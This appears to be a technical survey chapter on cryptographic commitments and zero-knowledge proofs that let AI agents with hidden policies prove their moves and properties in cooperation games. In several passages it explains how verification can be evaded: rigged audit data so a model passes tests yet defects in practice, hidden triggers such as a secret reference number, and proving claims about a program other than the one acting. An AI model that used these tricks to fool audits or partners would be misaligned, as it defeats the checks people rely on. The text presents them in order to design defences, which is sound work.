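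If the seller offers two items and the buyer wants only one, the other item's exact price stays hidden. Suppose the prices are 6 and 9, and the buyer values the items at 10 and 11. The buyer gets the first item for 6, a gain of 4, and learns only that the second costs at least 7, since at any lower price it would have been the better purchase.

Under some selling rules, a buyer can do better by lying about how much it values the item. Suppose a seller charges one price for a 50% chance of getting the item and a second price for raising the chance to 100%. A buyer gets nothing unless half its reported value is at least the first price. If the prices are 6 and 2, a buyer who values the item at 10 gets nothing by telling the truth, but can claim a value of 12 and get the item for 8. Canetti and colleagues show that honesty is always the buyer's best choice in this scheme exactly when the first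 price is no higher than the second. To protect honest buyers, the seller proves this inequality before the buyer reports a value, without revealing either price.

### The general protocol

For arbitrary mechanisms, Canetti and colleagues use a protocol with two main steps. In the commitment step, the seller publishes a commitment to the mechanism's description and a zero-knowledge proof that no honest buyer can expect a loss from taking part and that honest reporting is best whatever the other buyers report. The buyers check the proof and then publicly report their values. In the running step, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed mechanism produces this outcome from those reports. Everyone sees a random string before the commitment, and another before the outcome if the mechanism involves chance.

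The protocol's guarantees depend on two chosen limits, the computing power *B* of a possible attacker and the attacker's chance of success ε. The protocol must be:

- **Implementing:** if the seller follows the instructions, the outcome is the one its mechanism gives, and all checks pass.
- **Committing:** whatever a seller with computing power *B* does, its commitment step fixes some mechanism with the promised properties. The probability that all checks pass and the outcome still differs from that mechanism's is at most ε.
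- **Hiding:** for any two mechanisms with the promised properties, no test within *B* can tell from the commitment step which one the seller chose, except with an advantage of at most ε. The same holds after the running step if both mechanisms give the same outcome on the actual reports and random bits.
- **Computationally unobtrusive:** the work for honest participants grows almost in proportion to the length of the mechanism and its property proof, and to the mechanism's running time. It grows more slowly than any power of *B* or of 1/ε.

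The theorem is that protocols with all these features exist for any mechanism whose promised properties have a formal proof of bounded length. It requires any one of several standard assumptions that certain problems are hard to compute, such as the assumption behind RSA encryption. The theorem doesn't establish how long a proof takes in practice. Canetti and colleagues say their pricing examples could run on a smartwatch, but a neural network's computation is far larger, and the proving time depends on the proof system.

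### A protocol for a player in a game

In a game, the hidden policy replaces the mechanism, the agent's observation replaces the buyers' reports, and the move replaces the outcome. Canetti and colleagues mentioned players with hidden strategies as an extension in the 2023 version of their paper, but left it out of the June 2026 version for brevity. The protocol below adapts their scheme to the deal between the two firms, but their theorem does not cover the whole protocol.

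1. **Agree on the format.** The owners agree on the network's architecture, its rounding rules, and the encoding of observations and moves. Rounding matters because the same weights can give C under one rule and D under another.
2. **Commit.** Each owner publishes a salted commitment *c* to its policy *p*.
3. **Prove knowledge of the opening.** Each owner proves that it knows a policy and salt that open *c*. An owner who copied someone else's commitment could not normally produce a new proof of this kind. The owner also proves any property it has promised.
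4. **Fix the observation.** Both sides sign the input *x* that the agent will receive, together with the number of the deal.
5. **Move.** The agent computes *a* = *p*(*x*) and sends the move.
6. **Prove.** The agent proves that the policy inside *c* gives *a* on *x*.
7. **Verify.** The other side checks the proof against the stored commitment and the signed observation.
8. **Penalise.** If the proof is invalid or missing at the deadline, the agreed penalty applies.

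Steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 come from the seller's protocol. The tool underlying that protocol allows any number of proofs about one commitment, so a policy without memory can use the same *c* for many deals.

The theorem does not address the problems raised by the other steps. A buyer can safely remain ignorant of the hidden price because honest reporting is best whatever the price is. A player has no such guarantee, since whether it should cooperate can depend on how the other side's hidden policy responds to what the player has proved about itself. Canetti and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a person choosing between hidden contracts from rival firms cannot pick the best one just by knowing that every contract has the promised properties. An agent choosing among several committed partners would have the same difficulty.

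The theorem also makes violations detectable without punishing them. Penalties have to come from a court, a contract or the loss of future business.

Even the equilibrium argument for conditional cooperation needs an adjustment, because it assumed that nobody can forge a proof. With real cryptography, forgery has a negligible but nonzero chance of success. A player who cooperates and also tries to guess a secret loses nothing by trying and does very slightly better than one who only cooperates, so plain cooperation is technically no longer a Nash equilibrium. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concept that ignores such tiny advantages. It compares the average payoffs from many plays with and without a deviation. In a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, no deviation comes out ahead noticeably more often than it falls behind.

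They prove that a Nash equilibrium of a game with perfect cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real protocols replace the perfect cryptography. This supports the earlier argument if the protocols' security depends on facts about the world, such as the difficulty of a computation. The result does not extend to protocols that assume most participants are honest, since self-interested participants may have a reason to cheat. If a committee signs the observations or holds the deposits, its members' incentives need a separate analysis.

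### Coins that neither side controls

Some policies choose their moves partly at random. One might forgive a partner's last defection 70% of the time, so that a single mistake doesn't end cooperation permanently. An owner who controls the random seed can keep redrawing until this policy plays D, which takes 3.3 draws on average. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes the same trick in statistics. An organisation that adds random noise to its figures to protect privacy can pick noise that shifts the result in its favour and blame chance.

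The remedy is a joint coin toss, which goes back to work by Blum in the early 1980s. After both sides have fixed the observation:

1. The agent draws a whole number from 0 to 99 and sends a salted commitment to it.
2. The partner draws a number from the same range and sends it openly.
3. The agent adds the two numbers modulo 100 to get *u*.
4. The policy plays C if *u* is below 70 and D otherwise.

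If the agent drew 83 and the partner sends 41, then *u* is 24 and the policy plays C. The agent cannot change its 83 after seeing the 41, and the partner chose 41 without knowing the 83. If at least one of them draws at random, every value of *u* is equally likely. The observation has to come first, because an owner who already knew *u* could look for an observation that leads to the move it wants.

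The agent could open its commitment afterwards so that the partner can check *u*, but this would gradually reveal the policy, because each toss would show whether a known number lies above or below the threshold. After 100 tosses, the partner would typically know the threshold to within about 2 points. It is better for the agent to keep its number sealed, make it part of the witness, and prove that *u* is the correct sum and that the policy plays *a* on *x* and *u*. The partner then sees only the moves, and after 100 of them its estimate of the 70% still has a standard error of 4.6 points.

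Canetti and colleagues use a toss like this to hide prices. A seller who wants $17 for an item can charge $1,000 with probability 1.7% and nothing otherwise. The buyer sees one of these two amounts and knows the draw was fair, but doesn't learn the probability.

### Memory that the owner cannot rewrite

An agent may also keep private notes. Suppose its policy raises a suspicion score after every late delivery and defects once the score reaches 3. If the proof covers only the policy, the observation and the move, the owner can insert a score of 3 whenever it wants to defect.

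To prevent this, the agent commits to its memory after every round. Let *m*ₜ be the memory after round *t* and *c*ₜ the salted commitment to it. The owner publishes *c*₀, the commitment to the starting memory, together with the policy commitment *c*. In round *t*, the agent proves that

- *c* contains a policy *p*, and *c*ₜ₋₁ contains a memory *m*ₜ₋₁,
- given *x*ₜ and *m*ₜ₋₁, this policy produces the move *a*ₜ and the new memory *m*ₜ, and
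- *c*ₜ contains *m*ₜ.

The partner checks that *c*ₜ₋₁ is the commitment it stored in the previous round. Because commitments are binding, the owner can't swap in a different memory between rounds. Each proof covers only one round, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the number of earlier rounds.

The scheme of Canetti and colleagues has only one commitment stage. An earlier version, which Canetti published with other co-authors in 2002, fits memory better because the prover can commit to more secrets over time and prove statements about all of them.

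*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a similar chain for AI agents. The proof for each turn takes in a hash of the previous state and produces a hash of the new one. The language model runs at a remote provider, and the proof shows that a reply came from that provider but not which weights produced it. A hidden policy would also need salted commitments instead of plain hashes, because a score from 0 to 3 is easy to guess.

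An owner might still continue the same memory in two ways and show each partner a different branch, or go back to an old state when a new partner arrives. *Beyond Memory* (2026), on the stored state of long-lived agents, requires every update to name the exact state it replaces, which must be the current one. Agents that don't trust each other's records could enforce such a rule with a public log that accepts only one successor for each *c*ₜ.

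None of this is necessary if the policy's only memory is the history that both sides have seen. The full history can then be part of *x*, although the proofs take more computation as the history grows.

### Inputs that the owner cannot invent

A chain of valid proofs is little use if the owner can make up the observations. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of weakness the source-integrity gap and assumes that the committed values in its own system are right.

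In a two-player game, much of the input is messages between the players, which both can sign. Other information has to come from someone the partner trusts. If the number of kept deals comes from a public registry, the registry can sign it. *Binding Agent ID* uses zkTLS to prove that data from a website or online service arrived over an encrypted connection from a particular server, so the server doesn't have to provide a special signature.

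An owner who holds several genuinely signed certificates can choose the one that produces the move they want. Suppose the registry certified 12 kept deals in March and 34 in June. The toy policy with a threshold of 20 plays D on the March certificate and C on the June one. An owner who wants to defect in July can submit the March certificate with a valid proof. Besides a signature, the input therefore needs a date or round number that the partner can check.

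*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) requires an agent to prove a statement containing such details before it may act. The statement identifies the agent, the policy that applies, the requested action and its context, and includes values that show the request is recent. The verifier must check separately that nobody has used the same proof before, which requires a record of earlier proofs. In the firms' game, the statement should likewise name both players, the deal and the round. Otherwise an agent could reuse a proof from one deal in another.

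Some observations are private, such as the amount of stock in a firm's warehouse. The agent can keep such a figure in the witness and prove that an independent inspector signed it. The proof shows who vouched for the figure, but the inspector may have miscounted. *Beyond Memory* similarly notes that commitments cannot make an agent's memories factually true.

### When the proof arrives

*A Review of zk-SNARKs* (2022) describes online card games in which players publish a hash of every action and reveal everything at the end. The players can detect cheating only then, and they have to void the whole game. Revealing the hands also shows how each player bluffs. If every action comes with a zero-knowledge proof, the other players can catch a false move immediately while the cards stay hidden.

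Even an immediate proof comes too late to influence a simultaneous move, but it can still determine who gets a deposit back or whether the firms deal again, and third parties can take it into account. These consequences restrain an owner only if it cares about them when its agent moves. A firm that plans to close next week, for example, may not care about its reputation.

If the cooperator moves first, the partner sees the C before responding, so the proof shows only that C came from the committed policy. That is useful only if the partner expects to face the policy again. The cooperator could instead seal its move and prove in advance that it is C, but the partner could then defect and collect 5.

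An advance proof is safe only if it is about a conditional rule, like the one in the previous section that plays C if the partner's proof passes. The owner can compute such a proof long before the game, but can't compute a proof of a move until after the observation.

### When the owner refuses to prove

Canetti and colleagues' committing guarantee applies only if all the checks pass. Suppose a seller has committed to a price of 40 and then learns that the buyer values the item at 90. The seller can break off and propose a new sale at 80. The buyer knows that the seller didn't finish, but the theorem doesn't cover what should happen next.

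In the joint coin toss, the agent learns *u* before the partner does. If the toss prescribes C but the owner would prefer D, the agent can claim a technical failure and ask for another toss. One repetition raises the chance of D from 30% to 51%.

*Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025) recounts that in Blum's coin-tossing protocol, a party that refuses to open its commitment loses the toss. Cleve later proved that two parties cannot guarantee a fair result if one must still produce a coin after the other quits. Adding rounds reduces the possible bias only slowly. According to *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021), Cleve and Impagliazzo showed that with *n* rounds, a party with unlimited computing power can shift the result by on the order of 1/√*n*, even if it can cheat only by quitting early. *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to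 Coin-Tossing* (2019) extends their result to coins with any chosen probability, which would include the 70% coin.

Many protocols guarantee only security with abort, which means the remaining parties need not produce a result if someone quits. In a game, however, the rules must also specify what each player receives when someone quits. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) analyses a coin-flipping game in which a player who quits generally gets 0 and the other gets 1, so quitting is no better than losing.

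Under the forgiving policy, a new toss turns C into D 30% of the time. Against a cooperating partner, D scores 5 and C scores 3, so the owner gains 2 from that change, and a new toss is worth 0.6 on average. If the penalty for each breakdown is more than 0.6, the owner does better by accepting the first result. The same penalty works when the rules allow any number of repetitions, because every new toss has the same expected gain. A missing proof shouldn't count as a D with no penalty, since D is the move the owner wanted. An owner who can send D by hand and skip the proof gains the full 2, so the penalty for that has to be above 2, as with the deposit in the previous section.

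The partner could also cause the breakdown by withholding its random number or its signature on the observation, making a proof impossible, and then claim the agent's deposit. To assign blame correctly, the enforcer needs to see the messages, set a deadline for each, and charge the player whose message is missing.

Honest agents sometimes miss deadlines too, because computers and networks fail. If an honest agent misses 1% of its deadlines and the penalty is 3, its average payoff falls by 0.03 per deal, which is small next to the 2 it gains from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Deadlines must also allow time to compute a proof, or a slow prover will look the same as one that refuses.

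## Proofs about what the hidden policy does

In the cooperative equilibrium built on hidden commitments, each owner proves before play that its policy plays C whenever the partner's proof has passed. We assumed that owners can produce such proofs, but how hard this is depends mainly on the form of the policy. If the toy policy's secret threshold is 100 or less, it plays C with every partner who has kept at least 100 deals. Its owner can prove that the committed threshold is at most 100, much as the seller proved a bound on the hidden price. A neural network's move depends on all its weights together rather than on a single number, and the network may have more possible inputs than anyone could try.

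### A private record or a private inspection

Two informal proposals aim to let a player show that it is willing to cooperate while revealing nothing else. In the first, which uses private histories, players publish each game's result under random tokens instead of their names, and each player keeps a secret that proves which token is its own. Before a new deal, a cooperator could prove to its partner that it owns the tokens from 30 games in which it played C, without anyone else learning of its record.

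The owner chooses which tokens to show, so an owner who cooperated 30 times and defected 30 times can present only the tokens from the 30 cooperations. A registry could give each owner one lasting identity and require a proof that covers every game under it, but then someone has to stop owners from registering twice. Even a complete record covers only past moves, and the owner may have replaced the policy since.

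The second proposal lets the partner inspect the policy while it stays encrypted. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it first:

1. The cooperator encrypts its policy with its own key and sends it to the partner.
2. The partner runs a checking program on the encrypted policy. The program outputs 1 if the policy looks trustworthy and 0 otherwise, and adds the partner's digital signature. The result is still encrypted.
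3. The cooperator decrypts the result, makes sure it is only a signed 0 or 1, and sends it back.
4. The partner checks its own signature, which the cooperator could not have forged.

Because the cooperator can see the answer but not the question, the partner could ask whether the secret threshold is above 500, then above 250 or 750, and so on, instead of checking for trustworthiness. Ten answers would identify one threshold out of 1,000. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because the property is part of the public statement and the owner does the computing. The partner gets an answer only to the question both sides agreed on.

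Any inspection of this kind is open to the objection that an agent can prove things about a policy it does not act on. Its owner could submit a cooperative program for inspection and let a different program make the moves.

A proof of each move answers most of this objection. Commitments are binding, so if the proof of the property and the proof of the move refer to the same commitment *c*, they concern the same policy. If that policy plays C on the agreed input, no valid proof exists for D. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a proof made afterwards shows only that the provider has a model that gives this output, not that this model produced it at the time. This is a slight weakness for a customer, but it makes no difference in a game, because a move that matches the committed policy has the same effect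 whichever program chose it.

The objection still holds wherever the owner can act without a proof. This includes moves made through other channels, and one-shot deals where the owner gains more from defecting than it loses by failing to prove its move.

### Scores on a set of tests

The most direct evidence about a policy is how it behaves in a sample of situations. South and colleagues built the first general system for proving test results about hidden models. The owner publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a test set and proves each output. The owner can combine these proofs into one that reveals only the final score. Later proofs of single outputs refer to the same hash, so a user can check that those outputs came from the tested model.

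A cooperator's test set would contain situations in which the partner's proof has passed, and the score would be the share of them in which the policy plays C. In South and colleagues' experiments, proving one output took 3 seconds for an image classifier with about 20,000 weights and 46 minutes for a language model with 250,000. At 46 minutes per proof, a test of 1,000 situations with one output each would take 32 days on one machine, although the owner could compute the proofs in parallel.

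A high audit score doesn't show that a model is accurate if its owner knew the test cases in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor wants proof that the insurer's model judges claims accurately. The insurer takes the audit cases with their correct answers, adds slightly altered copies of each, marked "deny", and trains a decision tree on all of them. The tree answers every audit case correctly and denies almost everything else. In experiments, models trained on data forged this way passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new cases of the same kind.

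Proving that the insurer trained the model correctly wouldn't help, because the training was correct and only the data was rigged. Common statistical comparisons of the training and audit data also fail to detect the attack. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. An owner could use the same trick to build a policy that plays C in every test situation and D in nearly every real one.

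The remedy is to fix the policy before anyone chooses the tests. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the owner first commits to a language model's weights. The auditor then picks the test texts, and the owner proves the model's score on them. The score can be prediction error, a comparison with an earlier version of the model, or a safety check such as how readily the model refuses harmful requests. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the network's main operations, so they don't measure a complete audit.

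If a policy defects in at least 1% of situations, the chance that it plays C in 300 tests that are both fresh and random is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A partner who sees C in all 300 can be fairly confident that the policy rarely defects in situations like those.

Both sides need to trust how the tests are chosen. A partner who picks them freely can work out the policy, for example by testing it on records of 19 and 20 kept deals. A joint coin toss, held after the owner has committed, can select the tests so that neither side controls them. Each new policy also needs new tests, since the owner has already seen the old ones.

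Even then, a random test can easily miss rare inputs. Suppose the policy defects only when the owner's offer contains a particular 20-digit reference number. Three hundred random situations will almost certainly not include that number, but the owner can put it in an offer whenever defecting would be worthwhile. The 1% in the calculation could also consist of the largest deals. Ruling out such exceptions requires a proof about every input in a range.

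### Certified behaviour over a whole region

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves statements about all inputs within a given distance of a chosen input. Its usual application is proving robustness, for instance that no small change to an image alters the label the network gives it. The same method can prove that a policy's score for C stays above its score for D for all of those inputs.

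No one can check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so PANDA uses CROWN, an existing method that bounds a network's output between straight lines. For example, a tiny policy might have one input, *x*, which is the size of a deal in thousands of dollars, and one hidden neuron, *h* = max(0, *x* − 6). The lead of C over D is *x* − 3 − 2*h*, and the owner wants to prove that it is positive for every *x* from 4 to 8.

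Bounding *x* and *h* separately combines the smallest *x*, 4, with the largest *h*, 2. This only shows that the lead is at least 4 − 3 − 4 = −3, which is too weak because *x* and *h* never take those values together. CROWN draws a line through the values of *h* at the two ends of the range, 0 at *x* = 4 and 2 at *x* = 8. Because *h* bends upwards, it never rises above this line, so *h* is at most (*x* − 4)/2. The lead is then at least *x* − 3 − (*x* − 4) = 1, so the policy plays C for every deal size in the range.

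In a larger network, CROWN repeats this layer by layer. The owner computes all the lines outside the proof, which saves a lot of proving time. The owner then commits to them along with the weights, and proves that they are valid and lead to the promised bound. For a neuron like the one above, the owner proves that the upper line meets the curve at both ends. For smooth, S-shaped neurons, Zhong and colleagues show that checks at four points are enough.

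Each proof in the table covers one region and was computed on one processor core:

| Network | Layers × neurons per hidden layer | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 2 × 20 | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| Choosing a lunar lander's actions | 3 × 64 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| Digit recognition | 3 × 1,024 | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Digit recognition | 4 × 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
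| Digit recognition, S-shaped (tanh) neurons | 4 × 1,024 | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters, whereas FairProof, an earlier system, handled only about 100. Without secrecy, CROWN certifies the largest networks in about half a second.

The lunar lander network is the closest to a game-playing policy, and 37 seconds is a reasonable time for a proof that an owner computes once, before play. But Zhong and colleagues measured a version without the zero-knowledge layer, which they expect to add only a small constant factor. The system also reveals the network's architecture. It works with rounded numbers, and they tested how the rounding affects the bounds but did not prove it harmless. CROWN's lines are sometimes too loose to prove a true claim, so an honest cooperator might have to retrain its policy until the method can certify it.

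Covering every relevant situation is harder than covering one region. Suppose a policy has ten inputs and the lines are tight enough only if the owner splits each input's range into ten parts. That makes 10¹⁰ regions. At 37 seconds each, proving them all on one core would take more than 11,000 years. Larger regions require fewer proofs but loosen the lines.

Language models are even harder to certify. One with 1.1 billion parameters has nearly 400 times as many as PANDA's largest network. A region around one text also covers only small shifts in its numerical encoding, while a partner can send any message. An owner could instead let a language model negotiate and leave the choice between C and D to a small committed network with a few inputs that both sides can verify. The certificate would then cover the network that makes the choice.

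### A rule for every move

An owner can avoid these difficulties by proving that each move obeys an agreed rule, whatever policy produced it. Gabbay (2026) proposes this in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*. The parties write the rule in formal logic, and a compiler turns it into an equation. The other side accepts an action only if the agent attaches a proof that the action satisfies the equation.

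In Gabbay's translation, 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. The statement "*s* equals *t*" becomes (*s* − *t*)², which is 0 exactly when it is true. "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Let *a* be 1 if the move is C and 0 if it is D, and let *b* be 1 if the partner's proof has passed and 0 otherwise. The rule for conditional cooperation, "*a* = 1 or *b* = 0", becomes

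> (*a* − 1)² × *b*² = 0.

If the partner's proof has passed and the agent plays D, the left side is 1 and the partner rejects the move. In the other three cases, the left side is 0.

The equation contains neither the policy nor its weights, so the rule applies equally to a language model, a three-line program and a human typing moves by hand. Because *a* and *b* are both public, the partner can check the equation without cryptography. Zero-knowledge proofs become useful when the rule depends on private facts. For example, a firm might have to deliver 500 units unless its stock is below 500. It could use a stock figure signed by an inspector to prove that it obeyed the rule, without revealing the figure.

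Gabbay describes the method and its mathematics but gives no proving times. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate cannot show that the parties chose the right rule.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to everything an agent does under a contract. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a fee of 300 euros. For every action it requests, the agent has to supply a formal proof that the action keeps to the contract, whatever happens while the action is under way. If the proof fails, the Airlock doesn't carry out the action.

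The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. No rating for the hotel is on record, so no proof can succeed. The agent requests a rating, which comes back as 5. Asking again returns the same recorded answer, so the agent has to choose another hotel. Once the agent has proved that the nights are booked and the visa has been granted, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the visa is refused or the contract expires first, the family gets its money back.

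Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold from its start to its end for every possible agent, including a malicious one. The theorem assumes that

- the proof checker accepts only correct proofs,
- the formal descriptions of the agent's tools cover everything the tools can do,
- the Airlock's own routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between the agent's actions, and
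- the Airlock runs as specified.

None of these assumptions is about the agent. In the game, a blocked move never happens, so a partner can rely on the rule before play starts.

The arrangement still requires trusted hardware. The parties use remote attestation to confirm that the Airlock is running the software they agreed on, and they have to trust whatever produces the attestation. The Airlock's proofs are ordinary formal proofs without zero knowledge. When the deal involves only digital assets, a smart contract could check a certificate like Gabbay's and make the payment itself, so neither side would depend on a special chip.

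An enforceable public rule often makes a hidden policy unnecessary, as does an ordinary deposit when the enforcer can tell cooperation from defection. The hidden policy still matters if the rule permits several moves, if nobody can write down what counts as cooperation, or if the owner wants to keep the rule secret. For example, a firm may not want to reveal which partners it considers reliable enough to trade with.

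### Finding out whether two hidden policies are equal

CliqueBot cooperates with exact copies of itself, so two owners who use it don't need to agree on a property to prove. Each owner already knows what its own policy does, so if they learn that their hidden policies are equal, each also knows what the other's policy does. They don't have to describe cooperation formally or certify any region of inputs.

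The simplest method is for both parties to publish unsalted hashes of their policies. Equal policies give equal hashes. But anyone else can see the match too, and rivals can test guesses against the hashes, as with the toy policy's threshold.

Salting a commitment prevents others from guessing the policy, but it also hides whether two commitments are to the same policy. Two owners who commit to the same policy with different salts publish unrelated strings. To learn whether their policies match and nothing more, they need a private equality test.

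One such test, like the hidden price, uses exponents modulo a prime. Each player hashes its policy to get a number. Suppose both policies hash to 3, and the players work modulo 23.

1. The first player picks a secret exponent, say 4, and sends 3⁴ = 81, which leaves remainder 12.
2. The second player picks 7 and sends 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves remainder 2.
3. Each raises the number it received to its own exponent. The first gets 2⁴ = 16. The second gets 12⁷, which also leaves remainder 16.
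4. They compare the results. Both have calculated 3 to the power 4 × 7, so the results agree.

If the second policy had given 4 instead, the second player would have sent 8, and the first would have calculated 8⁴, which leaves remainder 2. Because 2 and 16 are different, the policies are too. The number 12 alone doesn't reveal the 3, because every other possible policy number would also give 12 with some exponent. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a rival who sees the complete exchange still has no practical way to test guesses.

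A dishonest player could enter a guess at the other player's policy instead of its own, or wait for the other's final result and copy it. To prevent this, each player must prove that it started from the policy in its commitment and used the same exponent in both steps. The proof must cover hashing all the weights, which takes a lot of computation for a large network, but the player can do that part once and commit to the resulting number.

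Two owners rarely arrive at identical weights independently, so if they have the same policy, they more likely bought it from the same supplier. The supplier could publish a single salted commitment *c* and give both customers the policy and the salt. Both would prove their moves under *c*, so no equality test would be needed.

But anyone can copy a published commitment. A defector could present the supplier's *c* as its own, receive C from a genuine customer and defect. It could never prove a move under *c*, but in a one-shot game the partner would find out too late. Zhong and colleagues use a definition of a commit-and-prove system that requires the prover to show that it knows the secret inside the commitment, which a copier doesn't know. Each player should therefore prove that it knows its own secret before the game.

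Like the proof of a move, this proof has to be fresh and name the two players. Otherwise the copier could pass the partner's challenge on to a real customer and return the customer's answer. With some commitment schemes, a copier can turn *c* into a different-looking commitment to the same policy without knowing the policy. Comparing the strings would not reveal the copy, but requiring a proof of knowledge would still stop the copier.

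A genuine customer, or a thief who has stolen the policy and the salt, passes all these tests and can still send D by hand. Equality shows only what the committed policy would do, so the players still need to prove that their moves came from it, with a penalty or a gate to enforce that requirement.

### Finding out whether two hidden policies are alike

Testing for exact equality is fragile because the hashes stop matching if one owner retrains the policy slightly, even if every move stays the same. Cooperation based on similarity needs a number that measures how differently the two policies act and that the players cannot forge.

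One obstacle is choosing whether to compare weights or behaviour, since neither is a reliable guide to the other. An owner can rearrange a network's hidden neurons, which changes the list of weights greatly but leaves the outputs identical, while a small change to the weights can turn C into D on an important input. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), on tracing the origins of language models, notes that models can behave alike without one being derived from the other, and that distances between weights help trace origins only while the models remain close. However, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains that two models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ internally.

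The other obstacle is that the prover in a zero-knowledge proof must know the whole witness. Here that would include both policies, and neither owner knows the other's. The owners would have to compute the comparison jointly with secure multi-party computation, which is much more resource-intensive for large networks than an ordinary proof. Alternatively, each owner could publish a summary of their own policy, prove that it is correct, and let anyone compare the summaries.

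Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, outline a version of this second approach. They record a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and use the average difference between the two as a fingerprint. In a test, their method matched all 76 modified models to the right original family. A hash then shortens the fingerprint to a few hundred bits, so that similar fingerprints produce hashes with most bits in common. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the hash came from the hidden weights. Xu and Sheng have built the fingerprint but describe the cryptographic part as theoretical. They add that an adversary may be able to construct a different model with a matching hash. A proof would not detect this, since the hash would come from that model's weights.

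Most existing work with proofs concerns a model's ancestry. Xu and Sheng cite HuRef, an earlier fingerprint that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify ownership of a model without revealing its weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that committed weight differences lead from a base model to a hidden model derived from it. Shared ancestry is weak evidence of cooperation, because an owner can fine-tune a cooperative model to defect. In Xu and Sheng's tests, ordinary fine-tuned models had similarities of 0.68 to 0.93 to their originals, and even models altered to remove their safety training stayed at about 0.5, while unrelated models scored close to 0. None of these systems proves that two hidden policies would make similar moves in a game.

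Two owners could combine existing techniques to prove roughly how often their hidden policies choose different moves. Both first commit to their policies, then use a joint coin toss to select 1,000 situations, and each proves which move its policy makes in every one. If the moves differ in 5% of the situations, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Publishing 1,000 moves reveals a lot about a simple policy, so the owners might prefer to keep the moves secret and count the differences through secure computation.

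The average can still hide the difference that matters most. Suppose one policy copies the other except that it defects when the measured similarity is high. If few test situations include a high similarity score, the two policies will look almost identical, so the measured similarity will be high and the copy will defect in the real game. The tests therefore have to concentrate on situations with a high score, where each policy is supposed to cooperate.

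## How a neural network's computation is turned into a proof

A neural network multiplies fractional numbers and applies nonlinear functions between the multiplications, but most proof systems accept only equations about whole numbers modulo a prime. The owner therefore has to translate the network into such equations before proving anything, and the translation can change what the policy does.

For example, suppose an agent has received two proposed deals and uses a tiny neural network to choose a move in each. The agent describes each deal with two numbers, one for the partner's record and one for how easily the agent could replace the goods. The network multiplies these numbers by four secret weights to get two hidden values per deal, then replaces any negative hidden value with 0, a function called ReLU. It combines the two resulting values into a score using two more secret weights.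 The agent plays C if the score is positive and D otherwise.

```
X = | 1.5  0.5 |    W = |  0.75  -0.5 |    v = |  1.75 |
    | 0.5  1   |        | -0.25   1   |        | -0.25 |
```

Each row of X is a deal. For the first deal, the hidden values are 1 and −0.25, ReLU turns −0.25 into 0, and the score is 1.75. For the second deal, the hidden values are 0.125 and 0.75, and the score is about 0.03. The network cooperates in both deals.

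### Whole numbers in place of fractions

The owner removes the fractions by multiplying every number by a fixed scale and rounding the result. This is fixed-point arithmetic, and converting a network to it is a form of quantisation. With a scale of 4, the rows of X become (6, 2) and (2, 4), the rows of W become (3, −2) and (−1, 4), and v becomes (7, −1).

The proof system does arithmetic modulo a prime, here 97. The numbers from 0 to 48 stand for themselves, and those from 49 to 96 stand for −48 to −1, so −2 becomes 95. Every true value must stay between −48 and 48, because 50 would be read as −47. Real systems often use primes of about 254 bits, which make the range more than large enough.

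Multiplying X by W gives 16 and −4 for the first deal and 2 and 12 for the second. Each result is a sum of products of two numbers scaled by 4, so its scale is 16. The network divides by 4 and rounds down to return to a scale of 4. Without this step, the scale would grow at every layer, and with eight binary digits after the point it would exceed a 254-bit prime after 31 layers.

After rounding and ReLU, the hidden values are 4 and 0 for the first deal and 0 and 3 for the second. The scores are 7 × 4 = 28 and 7 × 0 − 3 = −3, so the whole-number network defects in the second deal, where the original cooperated. If the owners had agreed to round halves up, the 2 would have become 1 instead of 0, the score would have been 4, and the agent would have cooperated.

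So the owner has to convert the network, test the converted version, commit to it and run only that version. An agent that ran the original would play C in the second deal with no valid proof of that move, and could lose its deposit without having cheated. Any proof that the network has some property must also be about the whole-number version. The two versions disagree less often with a finer scale. At a scale of 256, both play C in this deal, but other inputs may still fall close enough to the threshold for them to disagree.

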